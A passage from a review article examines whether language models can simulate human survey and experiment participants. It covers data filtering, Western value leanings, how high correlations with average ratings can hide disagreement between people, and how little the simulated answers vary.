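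Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on the websites in their collection. One classifier, trained on examples similar to those used for GPT-3's classifier, put 33% of home inspectors' pages in its lowest-scoring tenth and 38% of news correspondents' pages in its highest. An English-language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some removed pages mixed languages, and others contained product or place names that the software did not recognise as English. But a country's wealth did not significantly predict how its pages scored, and the filters generally removed a smaller share of individuals' pages than of organisations'. One common set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. The filters therefore seem to slightly reduce the crawl's excess of company text.

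Newer audits suggest that which text gets removed depends heavily on the filter a developer picks. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged as harmful. Of the sentences in this set that mentioned Central Americans, a list of sexual words flagged 99.3%, while HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, flagged 0.4%. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged text they reviewed. The audit covers the people mentioned in the sentences, who may not be the people who wrote them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, showed that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reverses the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision for about 7% of them. People who already write in that style thus have an advantage unrelated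 to what they know.

Finally, developers can show a model some sources more often than others, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, whose training mix it published in 2020. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 82% of the tokens OpenAI had collected, but only 60% of those the model saw in training. Pages linked from Reddit went from about 4% to 22%, and Wikipedia from 0.6% to 3%. Gururangan and colleagues cite 2016 figures showing that 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. OpenAI gave the linked pages nearly six times their share of the collection, so those users' taste in reading had a large influence on what GPT-3 learned, even though most of them had written none of the pages.

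### Agreement with people in different countries

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, found a pattern that would be expected if models most resemble the people who supply the most text. They compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with psychological data from many countries, including the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family and politics. GPT most resembled people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Similarity fell as cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of -0.70, which means that cultural distance can account for about half of the variation in similarity between countries.

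In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities that an Anthropic model gave to the possible answers with the shares of people in each country who chose them. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's, though sometimes in stereotyped ways. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

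The South American result is hard to explain if a model's opinions simply reflect how much text each region supplies. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material made up less than 0.2% on average. The audit covered different data from that used to train Anthropic's model, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model's answers can presumably match the opinions of people in a country with little text because those opinions resemble those of people who wrote a lot.

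Later studies also found Western leanings, though they disagree about which part of the West. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that their values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person" and placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular their people's values are and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression. The answers landed among the countries of Catholic Europe. When the prompt named a country, the answers fell short of that country's real position.

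A developer's location doesn't seem to determine whose values a model's answers resemble, either. On the Hofstede questionnaire, a widely used survey of national values, the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 gave answers close to those of people in the United States, as did OpenAI's GPT-5. IT Brief New Zealand reported in 2026 that Atari's team had repeated its analysis with newer models and questions in Spanish, and that language alone did not explain the pattern.

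*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether language models could predict people's survey answers better than a simple table. It used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, with 16 World Values Survey questions and respondents from 63 countries. The prompts gave each respondent's country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. The table, built from other respondents' data, gave the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. Every model was less accurate than the table, by 11 to 22 percentage points. On a survey of Americans, the best models tied with the table. The two surveys asked different questions, so the contrast can't show exactly how much worse the models do outside the United States, but it suggests that newer models still struggle with differences between countries.

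There is strong evidence that models lean Western, but weaker evidence that the supply of text causes this. The countries that supply a lot of text also tend to be rich and to have much else in common. Post-training shifts answers too, and Western companies oversee it for many of the models in these studies. A better test would look at places that supply a lot of text but are culturally distant from the United States, or the reverse. Russian, for example, has twice as many pages as its share of speakers would suggest. If supply matters most, models should do better with Russians than Russia's cultural distance from the United States would predict.

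### Experiments that change the text

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by training a model on different text and seeing whether its answers change. Feng and colleagues did so in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They further pretrained two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news or Reddit posts from the political left, centre or right. Then they measured the models' responses to statements from the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores economic and social views. Left-leaning and right-leaning text generally moved the models' scores in the same direction as the text.

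Most of the shifts were small. The models had already learned from a large, mixed collection, and a relatively short period of training on partisan text did not replace what they had learned. The experiment shows that pretraining text can influence the opinions a model expresses, but it doesn't measure how much of a current model's opinions come from its text. The models were tiny by today's standards. A position on a political questionnaire is also an average, so a model could move to the left without learning anything about how people on the left disagree with each other.

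Andreas came closer to testing variety with his artificial encyclopedia. His network learned from equal numbers of three types of author and reproduced them in nearly equal proportions. An equivalent experiment with real people would vary the proportions of writers from two countries in the training text, then check whether the distribution of a base model's answers changed to match. Researchers would have to train each version from scratch, which is expensive for a large model.

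*Web search in Latin America* (2026) reviews research suggesting that training multilingual models on more representative text is typically not enough to improve their local knowledge. *Alignment Debt* cites a study in which further training on culturally relevant data improved performance by only a few percentage points. These results concern knowledge and performance, and opinions may be easier or harder to learn. Latam-GPT, a project to train a model exclusively on Latin American data, could be a useful comparison if researchers tested the model against surveys from the region.

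### The difficulty of tracing text to its writers

Auditors would struggle to count the people behind the training text even if they had all of it. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to use web addresses to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb, an English-language collection, and FineWeb-2. An address ending in ".de", for instance, suggests Germany. The method found a region for only 25.6% of the documents.

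Many of those labels are doubtful. The highest-confidence labels were checked in a sample. Among pages that declared a region, 41.4% of the labels matched it, and 21.9% of labels matched the server's location. These checks are also imperfect, since a blogger in Peru can rent a server in Virginia. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore warn against treating the labels as the locations of authors or readers.

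Auditors of filters face a similar problem when developers don't release their programs or data. *Data Caricatures* (2025), for example, had to reconstruct a filter that Google used for its PaLM model. One of the book collections the researchers needed was unavailable, so they substituted books from Project Gutenberg, which are mostly old enough to be out of copyright. Anyone who wanted to reweight a model's training text to match a population would have to work from reconstructions like this one, and still wouldn't know the age, politics or nationality of most of the writers.

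## Comparisons with average human answers

The review by Ahn, Mao and Lee showed that most researchers who use simulated answers test them only against the average human answer to each item. This test is easy to run because psychologists have already published average ratings for many scenarios, words and survey questions, and a model can rate them all. The results are often impressive, but a correlation close to 1 is much weaker evidence about the variety of human minds than it might seem.

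### The correlation of 0.95

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported the best-known result, a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's average ratings. They collected 464 scenarios from five psychology papers in which people had rated the morality of acts such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. They had text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, rate the same acts from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). To show the model how people use the scale, they included a few other scenarios with people's ratings in the prompt. According to the forum post *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, they drew these examples at random from 16 kept out of the test.

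A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and the average human ratings means that a straight-line fit accounts for about 90% (0.95 squared) of the variance in the human averages across scenarios. An older language model had reached 0.79 on the easier task of labelling acts as immoral or not.

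For one of the five sets of scenarios, the researchers also looked at men, women and different age groups separately, and found correlations above 0.93 for every group. A model with no information about gender or age could have produced the same figures, so they don't show that the model captures variety.

Dillion and colleagues called their finding "just one anecdote". They suspected that moral scenarios might be unusually easy for a model, because people's judgements depend heavily on whether someone acted on purpose, caused damage or hurt a vulnerable victim, and the wording usually makes these obvious. GPT-3.5 did worse on some moral conflicts. For example, it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

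The researchers also checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the scenarios. They gave it the beginning of a scenario, and it continued differently from the published text. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but GPT-3.5 may still have seen the scenarios in training, because a model can learn from a passage without being able to recite it.

### Gaps behind a high correlation

Matthew Grizzard, whose earlier research had supplied some of the 464 scenarios, later led a study comparing 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations with ratings from text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4o. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were again high, but that ChatGPT's ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and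 bad acts as worse.

A high correlation can occur despite such gaps because it doesn't measure how far apart the ratings are. Suppose people's average ratings of five acts are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates the same acts −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation is 1, although the model is wrong about four of the acts and its average error across all five is 1.2 points. A researcher could rely on this model to find out which act people consider worst, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether people see an act as a minor lapse or an outrage.

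The models in Grizzard's study also used few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine different scores and the other gave 16, while the human ratings included 57 different values. If those 57 values are averages, the comparison is a little unfair, because an average can fall between points on a scale, while a single rater using a nine-point scale can give only nine scores. Still, the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different, which is a problem for anyone who needs fine distinctions.

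Agreement was much weaker in the rewording experiment by Schröder and colleagues, who altered a few words or letters in 30 of Dillion's scenarios. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded versions, and had four models rate both versions ten times. The table gives average ratings for four of the changes.

| Change in the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
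|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

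Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama-3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur. The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.97 and 0.99 for the original scenarios, but only between 0.46 and 0.64 for the reworded ones.

The instructions, which were the same for people and models, stated that surprising words were not errors. The models may still have treated "shave" as a typing error and silently corrected it. If so, the researcher would get the wrong ratings even from a model that could judge the ethics of shaving correctly.

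The original 30 scenarios were also so clear-cut that almost any sensible rater would have scored well. People's average ratings were at least 2.4 for every good act and −1.96 or lower for every bad act. Someone who rated every good act 1 and every bad act −1 would have a correlation of 0.99 with those averages, as high as any of the four models. A correlation of 0.99 on these scenarios therefore shows little more than an ability to tell good from bad. This method would probably do less well on the full set of 464 because those scenarios are more varied.

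Agreement between models and people also depends on the topic. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70B, and found that agreement varied from one experiment to another. A high correlation on one set of scenarios is therefore weak evidence that the models will match people on another.

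Exaggeration like that in Grizzard's study also appears in the Moral Machine experiment, where people decide whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. People's preference for humans over animals has a strength of 0.6, meaning they spare the humans about 80% of the time and the animals about 20%. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports a strength above 0.9 for GPT-4 models. The models also had stronger preferences for sparing people who obey the law (0.6, against 0.3 for human respondents) and between the sexes (0.4, against 0.1). A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a strength of 1 for every preference. Most of GPT-4's preferences were weaker than that, but they were closer to 1 than people's were, as one would expect if models partly replace the range of people's judgements with the most common one.

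### How many people a model is worth

Trott (2024) tested the claim about millions of minds more directly in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*. The average of several people's ratings is usually more accurate than one person's, because individual quirks cancel out. If a model's answers combine many people's judgements, they should be about as accurate as the average of a large group. Trott therefore measured how many people's ratings must be averaged to outperform GPT-4, and called the result the "number needed to beat".

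In the four tasks, raters judged how concrete an English word's meaning is, how positive or negative it is, and how much the word sounds like what it means. They also judged how closely related a word's meanings are in two sentences, such as one about a marinated lamb and one about a friendly lamb. Trott took published average ratings as the standard, had GPT-4 rate the same items and recruited several hundred new raters. He then averaged the ratings of randomly chosen groups of increasing size, starting with one person, and looked for the smallest group whose average correlated significantly better with the standard than GPT-4's ratings did.

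| Task | GPT-4's correlation with the standard | One person's correlation, on average | People needed to beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related meanings | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Sounding like the meaning | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| Positive or negative | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

These correlations compare only the order in which raters place the words. The more common type of correlation also accounts for the distances between ratings. By that measure, GPT-4 was no better than a single person on related meanings, but no group of Trott's raters beat it on positive and negative words. Trott concluded that GPT-4 reflects the judgement of more than one person, but not of a particularly large crowd, and that the size of the crowd varies with the task. He doubted that the numbers would hold in other languages.

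Eleven people is far fewer than millions, but the number needed to beat measures a model's accuracy, not how many minds it can represent. A model that produced only the exact population average for each word would have an infinite score, because no group of raters, however large, could beat it, yet it would capture none of the variety in their opinions. A model that could reproduce every rater's opinions perfectly, and answered each time as one rater chosen at random, would be no more accurate than a single person. Trott's measure would therefore rank it far below the first model, even though it had captured all of that variety.

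### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists use averages most in experiments. They typically give one group a treatment, such as a persuasive message, and compare its average response with that of a group that received no message or a different one. The difference between the two averages is the treatment effect.

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects. GPT-4's had 0.89 and GPT-3.5's only 0.07, although OpenAI released the two models within a few months of each other. This was early evidence that models could predict such effects, but it came from a single experiment,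 and a model may do well on one by luck.

Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published much broader evidence in *Nature* in 2026. They assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar's team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, along with the messages and questions from each experiment, and asked it to predict how those people would respond. They then compared the average simulated responses across conditions, as one would with real participants.

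The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper from the same project, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different collection of 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training text. The *Nature* study also found high correlations for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training text ended, and for predictions from open-weight models.

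GPT-4's predictions are the best evidence so far against the objection that models can be trusted only on questions people have already answered. GPT-4 had not read the results of these experiments, so it must have learned something general about how Americans react to messages. But the experiments were all surveys in which people read text and answered questions, which is close to what a language model does anyway.

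GPT-4 was far less reliable about the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in a commentary on the study that GPT-4's estimates were around twice as large as the real results. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who planned an experiment around an estimate twice the real size would recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

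One possible cause is that simulated people respond too uniformly. If a message moves half of its real readers by one point and the rest not at all, the average effect is half a point. If every simulated reader reacts like the persuadable half, the predicted effect is one point. This would produce the kind of inflation that Bickley describes, though the model may also overestimate how persuasive messages are.

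Correlations were lower than in the study's main collection for the 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as the model, so the task itself seems to be harder. The treatments in a megastudy often aim at the same outcome, and ranking similar treatments is presumably harder than telling a strong treatment in one experiment from a weak one in another.

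Other collections of experiments give a broadly similar picture. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) ran GPT-4 through 154 published psychology and management experiments and reproduced 76% of their 618 main effects. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used a language model to predict the conclusions of 276 field experiments, which study behaviour in everyday settings. Average accuracy was 78%, but the predictions were almost always right for 71% of the conclusions and almost always wrong for 18%. Because the wrong predictions were as consistent as the right ones, repeating the question would not have helped identify the errors.

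Even a perfect prediction of every average treatment effect would not show which people respond to a treatment. A message that raises half its readers' answers by a point and lowers the other half's by a point has an average effect of zero, as does a message that changes no one's answer.

### What averaging removes

A standard way to describe ratings shows why agreement with averages reveals so little about variety. Each rating is the sum of five parts:

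rating = general level + question effect + person effect + person-by-question effect + noise

For moral ratings, the general level is the average of everyone's ratings of all the acts. The question effect is how far a particular act's average rating is above or below that level, so murder has a strongly negative one. The person effect is a rater's overall tendency to be lenient or harsh. The person-by-question effect is the part of someone's lasting opinion about a particular act that the previous three don't account for, such as an otherwise harsh person's tolerance of tax evasion. Noise is whatever would change if the same person rated the same act again.

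Averaging over all the people who answered a question removes nearly everything that differs between them. The person effects add up to zero across the whole group by definition, because they are deviations from the group's own average. The person-by-question effects for any one act add up to zero for the same reason. If the group is large, the noise roughly cancels out as well. That leaves:

item mean = general level + question effect

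A correlation across questions also ignores the general level, since adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation. So a model's correlation with item means depends only on how closely its answers follow the question effects. The correlation would be the same whether people held almost identical opinions or disagreed strongly, as long as the averages stayed the same.

Trott's results give a rough idea of how much this leaves out. When people rated how much words sound like what they mean, an individual's ratings correlated with the published averages at only 0.37 on average. Squaring this suggests that the question effect accounted for roughly 14% of the differences among one person's ratings. For related meanings, the same calculation gives about 61%. The rest combines the person-by-question effect and noise. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the same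 people again and see which of their deviations from the average recurred.

### Two camps and eleven acts

In a hypothetical population, everyone rates five acts −4 and five other acts 4. They disagree only about an eleventh act, which half of them rate −3 and the other half 3. A model matches everyone's ratings of the first ten acts and rates the eleventh 0.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Average of all people | Model |
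|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five bad acts | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Five good acts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Eleventh act | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | |

The model's ratings correlate perfectly with the average and at about 0.98 with each camp. But on the only act that people disagree about, its rating is 3 points away from every person's. The two camps are 6 points apart on that act, and their ratings still correlate at 0.90 because they agree about everything else.

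Now suppose a different model matches camp B and gives the eleventh act a 3. It is exactly right about half the population, but its correlation with the average falls to 0.98. The test therefore gives a better score to the model whose answer nobody shares. Measuring squared errors instead would not change the ranking. An answer of 0 has a squared error of 9 for everyone. An answer of 3 has an error of 0 for camp B and 36 for camp A, or 18 on average. The average is always the single answer that minimises squared errors, even if no real person would give it.

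Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found that GPT-3.5's repeated answers to some questions hardly varied. If people were split between −3 and 3 on such a question, a researcher who asked the model many times would probably not discover both camps.

Real questions rarely divide people so neatly, though some come fairly close. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a dilemma in which someone could hand an employee over to smugglers to save the other employees' lives. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), 29.7% of people chose 1 and 33% chose 5, 6 or 7. The average was about 3.4. Claude Sonnet answered 3, close to the average, but only about one person in eight chose 3. ChatGPT answered 2, which was equally uncommon among people.

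In the reworded scenarios of Schröder and colleagues, people rated the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4. The standard deviation was 2.93, so many people's ratings must have been far from the average. GPT-4o-mini answered 3.81, but even an answer of −1.35 would not have shown that the question was divisive.

The same arithmetic explains how GPT-3.5 could have a correlation above 0.93 with every gender and age group. Dillion and colleagues describe only one set of ratings from the model, so they presumably compared the same ratings with each group's averages. Suppose two groups' ratings vary equally across questions, and a model returns the average of the two. If the groups have a correlation of r with each other, the model's correlation with each group is:

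√((1 + r) / 2)

In the eleven-act example, the camps' correlation with each other, r, is 0.90, and the formula gives 0.98. For the model to reach 0.93 with both groups, r needs to be at least 0.73. This leaves room for more disagreement than the example contains. If we add a twelfth act on which the camps swap sides, with camp A rating it 3 and camp B rating it −3, they are 6 points apart on two of the twelve acts, and r drops to 0.80. A model that rates both disputed acts 0 still has a correlation of 0.95 with each camp.

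Men and women may well have agreed about nearly all of Dillion's scenarios. In that case one set of ratings would suit both groups, and the model would have little variety between them to capture. But correlations above 0.93 would be unsurprising whether or not the groups agreed that closely. To test whether a model can reproduce the differences between groups, researchers have to calculate the difference between the groups' ratings for each act, ask the model to answer as a member of each group, and compare the differences in its answers with the real ones.

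### Correlation across questions and across people

All the correlations with average answers described so far are calculated across questions (or across treatments, in experiments). On a graph of one of these correlations, each point is a question, with the model's answer on one axis and people's average answer on the other. A high correlation means the model gives higher ratings to the questions that people rate higher.

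To test whether a model captures individuals, a researcher needs a correlation across people, where each point is a person and all the points concern the same question. A high correlation means that the model predicts higher ratings for the people who gave higher ones. For the eleventh act, a model that predicts 0 for everyone produces a flat line of points, so the correlation is undefined. A model that predicts −1 for each member of camp A and 1 for each member of camp B would underestimate how strongly people feel, but its correlation across people would be 1.00.

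Researchers can easily mix up the two by putting every person's rating of every question on the same graph. In the example, each person then contributes 11 points. If the model predicts the population's average for everyone, its predictions have a correlation of 0.97 with people's actual ratings. The model seems to predict individuals extremely accurately, although it made the same 11 predictions for all of them. Nearly all of the correlation arises because everyone condemns five acts and approves of five others. Subtracting each question's average from both the ratings and the predictions removes this effect. The model's predictions all become 0, which shows that they contained no information about how individuals differ.

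News coverage can also blur the distinction between predicting group patterns and predicting what an individual thinks. In August 2026, TechRadar ran *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* under a headline about ChatGPT "predicting human thoughts". The research concerned aggregate patterns in about 600 people's answers to personality questions, which a model could anticipate without information about what any one of them thought. Digital twins have the harder task of matching individuals, and Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that so far they do not replicate the views of the people they represent.

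This distinction will still be necessary as models improve. Newer models may respond properly to an elderly mosquito and stop exaggerating the effects of messages, which would be real improvements. But a correlation with item means can't exceed 1.00, and the model in the eleven-act example reached 1.00 without matching anyone's opinion of the eleventh act.

### When an average is enough

A defender of simulated participants could reply that many researchers need only an average. For example, a psychologist preparing a memory experiment may need two lists of equally concrete words, but not need to know which raters found "justice" slightly more concrete than the others did. A charity that has drafted ten appeals but can afford to test only three wants to know which three are most likely to work.

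The evidence supports such uses fairly well. Trott estimates that getting better concreteness ratings from people than from GPT-4 would cost almost ten times as much, and getting better ratings of how positive words are would cost over 30 times as much. On the concreteness task, combining GPT-4's ratings with those of up to five people gave better results than either the people or the model alone. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, too, GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone.

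The charity would still have to test its three appeals on people before relying on an estimate of how much money the appeals would raise. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes exploratory research from research that needs valid estimates of causal effects, where simulated answers have to meet stricter assumptions. For opinion polls, even the averages are doubtful. In the Pew Research Center's test, simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

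Some decisions that seem to depend only on an average also depend on how people's answers vary. Suppose a company asks people to rate two new toothpastes from −4 to 4. Everyone gives the mint one a 0. Half of them give the liquorice one a 3, and the other half give it a −3. Both average 0, but only the liquorice toothpaste has people who would change brands to get it. If the company had only a model's predictions of the averages, it would have no reason to prefer the liquorice toothpaste, even if those predictions were perfect.

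## Comparisons of how widely answers vary

To choose between the mint and the liquorice toothpaste, the company would need to know how far people's answers spread around the average. A simulation can help only if its answers spread in the same way. To test this, researchers collect many simulated answers to the same question by asking one model repeatedly, giving one model many persona prompts, or asking many models. They then compare these with many people's answers, usually by standard deviation for ratings, by the share choosing each option for multiple-choice questions, and by how similar the texts are to one another for written answers.

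### One model asked many times

Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, argued that giving a model the same prompt 1,000 times is like asking one participant the same question 1,000 times. The variation in the answers reflects the model's confidence in its response, whereas psychologists usually want to know how people differ.

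Suppose half of a population always rates an act −3 and the other half always rates it 3, while a model answers −3 or 3 at random. A thousand answers from the model will look like a thousand people's, with an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 3. But if a researcher asks again a week later, every person will repeat their earlier rating, while the model will repeat its earlier rating only about half the time. Raising the model's temperature can make its answers vary more in this random way, but it can't give a simulated respondent a lasting opinion.

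A model is not comparable to a single participant if its probabilities match the shares of people who hold each view, because its repeated answers to one question are then like answers from people picked at random. In early tests of OpenAI's models, the probabilities were often far from those shares.

Park and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the surveys from 14 psychology studies, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a question that the analysis depended on, so the planned comparison was impossible. All 1,040 runs chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50. On political orientation, 1,026 of 1,030 runs chose the most conservative option and the other four chose "moderate". Park and colleagues called this the "correct answer" effect, because GPT-3.5 seemed to treat matters of opinion as if they had a right answer. Its answers to other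 questions did vary. The long-term goals it gave, for example, included fluency in Spanish, a career as a freelance software developer and financial freedom.

A lack of spread can also distort an experiment's results. Psychologists often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. One of the 14 studies tested whether people find a cheaper gift from an expensive category more generous than a more expensive gift from a cheap category. The effect was 0.78 in a large replication with people and 9.25 with GPT-3.5. An effect that large on a rating scale is nearly impossible unless the answers barely vary.

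Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire about six moral values, such as loyalty and purity, 1,000 times. Even with the settings that produced the most variable answers, the variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of people from 19 populations, which means the standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller. Combining 19 populations makes the human spread larger than it would be in one country. But on a personality test, ChatGPT's answers also varied less than those within every demographic group the researchers examined.

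The moral ratings that Schröder and colleagues collected for their rewording experiment show the same pattern for a somewhat newer model. On a scale from −4 to 4, about 190 people rated each act, and GPT-4o-mini rated each act ten times.

| Act | People's average | People's standard deviation | GPT-4o-mini's average | GPT-4o-mini's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a wheelchair user get across a busy junction | 3.32 | 1.01 | 3.76 | 0.04 |
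| Executing surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | 2.37 | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| Running on the course during a marathon in order to win | 1.22 | 2.68 | −3.90 | 0.03 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in | 1.22 | 2.22 | −3.28 | 0.60 |
| Giving one's coat to someone when it is cold | 3.09 | 1.21 | 3.04 | 2.47 |

Across the 30 original acts, the standard deviation of people's ratings ranged from 1.0 to 2.4, while GPT-4o-mini's was below 0.3 for all but one. The exception was giving away a coat, where the model's standard deviation was twice as large as people's. Nine ratings of about 3.8 and a single −4 would produce the model's figures. If that is what happened, one stray answer made the model's ratings vary more than those of 190 people, and a researcher who looked only at the standard deviation might have mistaken this for real disagreement.

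Some of the human spread is noise too, but Schröder and colleagues asked each person only once, so their data can't show how much.

### Many personas and one model

Persona prompts give a model different people to imitate, but its answers can still vary less than real people's. In 2023, political scientists prompted ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo with the age, race, income, party and other characteristics of 7,530 real respondents to the American National Election Studies, and asked how warmly each simulated voter felt towards various groups on a scale from 0 to 100. All the average ratings were within one standard deviation of the real ones, but the simulated voters often differed from each other much less than real voters did, particularly in their feelings towards racial and religious groups.

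This would mislead anyone who used the simulation to plan a survey. The number of participants needed to detect a change is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the size of the change. Since 2012, the gap between how voters feel about their own party and the other one grew by 7.8 points in the real data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in the simulation, with a standard deviation of 16.1. The squared ratios are 16.2 for the real data and 1.7 for the simulation, so a researcher who trusted the simulation would recruit about a tenth of the people needed.

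Studies from 2026 still find that language models' answers vary too little. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared silicon samples, which are survey answers generated by language models, with human answers to the World Values Survey. The silicon samples had a smaller standard deviation on every question, averaging only 23% or 24% of the human one, depending on the sampling method. They came closest on homosexuality, at about 70%. The paper attributes this to the models identifying homosexuality as the one moral question that seriously divides Singapore. Models may reproduce disagreement better on topics that people have argued about in writing, but a single question is weak evidence for that.

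In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the average answers of simulated respondents put 22 questions in an order fairly close to people's, with a correlation of 0.71, but the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) had newer models rate the similarity of pairs of everyday things, such as a cow and a goat. They created 24 simulated participants per model by assigning names such as "Ms. Olson". The average ratings of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated with people's averages at 0.78 and 0.77, but no model adequately captured how people differed. This test of variation is limited because the human ratings came from only eight people, who give a rough idea of normal variation at best, and because a surname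 gives a model very little information about how someone thinks.

How much a silicon sample varies also depends on how the researcher asks the question. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) used survey questions that let people tick several options. When each simulated respondent had to choose a set of options, 66 of the 128 combinations of model and option had no respondent who ticked that option. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. When the researchers instead asked how likely each persona was to tick each option, every option had an estimated share above zero.

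If a model gives every persona a 20% chance of having visited an emergency room, and each persona answers with the more likely option, nobody in the simulated sample will report a visit. On surveys with comparable populations, the same models came about twice as close to the published results when researchers asked them directly what share of the population would choose each option, instead of simulating respondents. However, even an accurate share doesn't show which people chose the option.

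### The dispute over the "Artificial Hivemind"

Ratings and tick boxes leave little room for originality, so some researchers have compared written answers. They usually measure similarity with an embedding model, a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and texts with similar content tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

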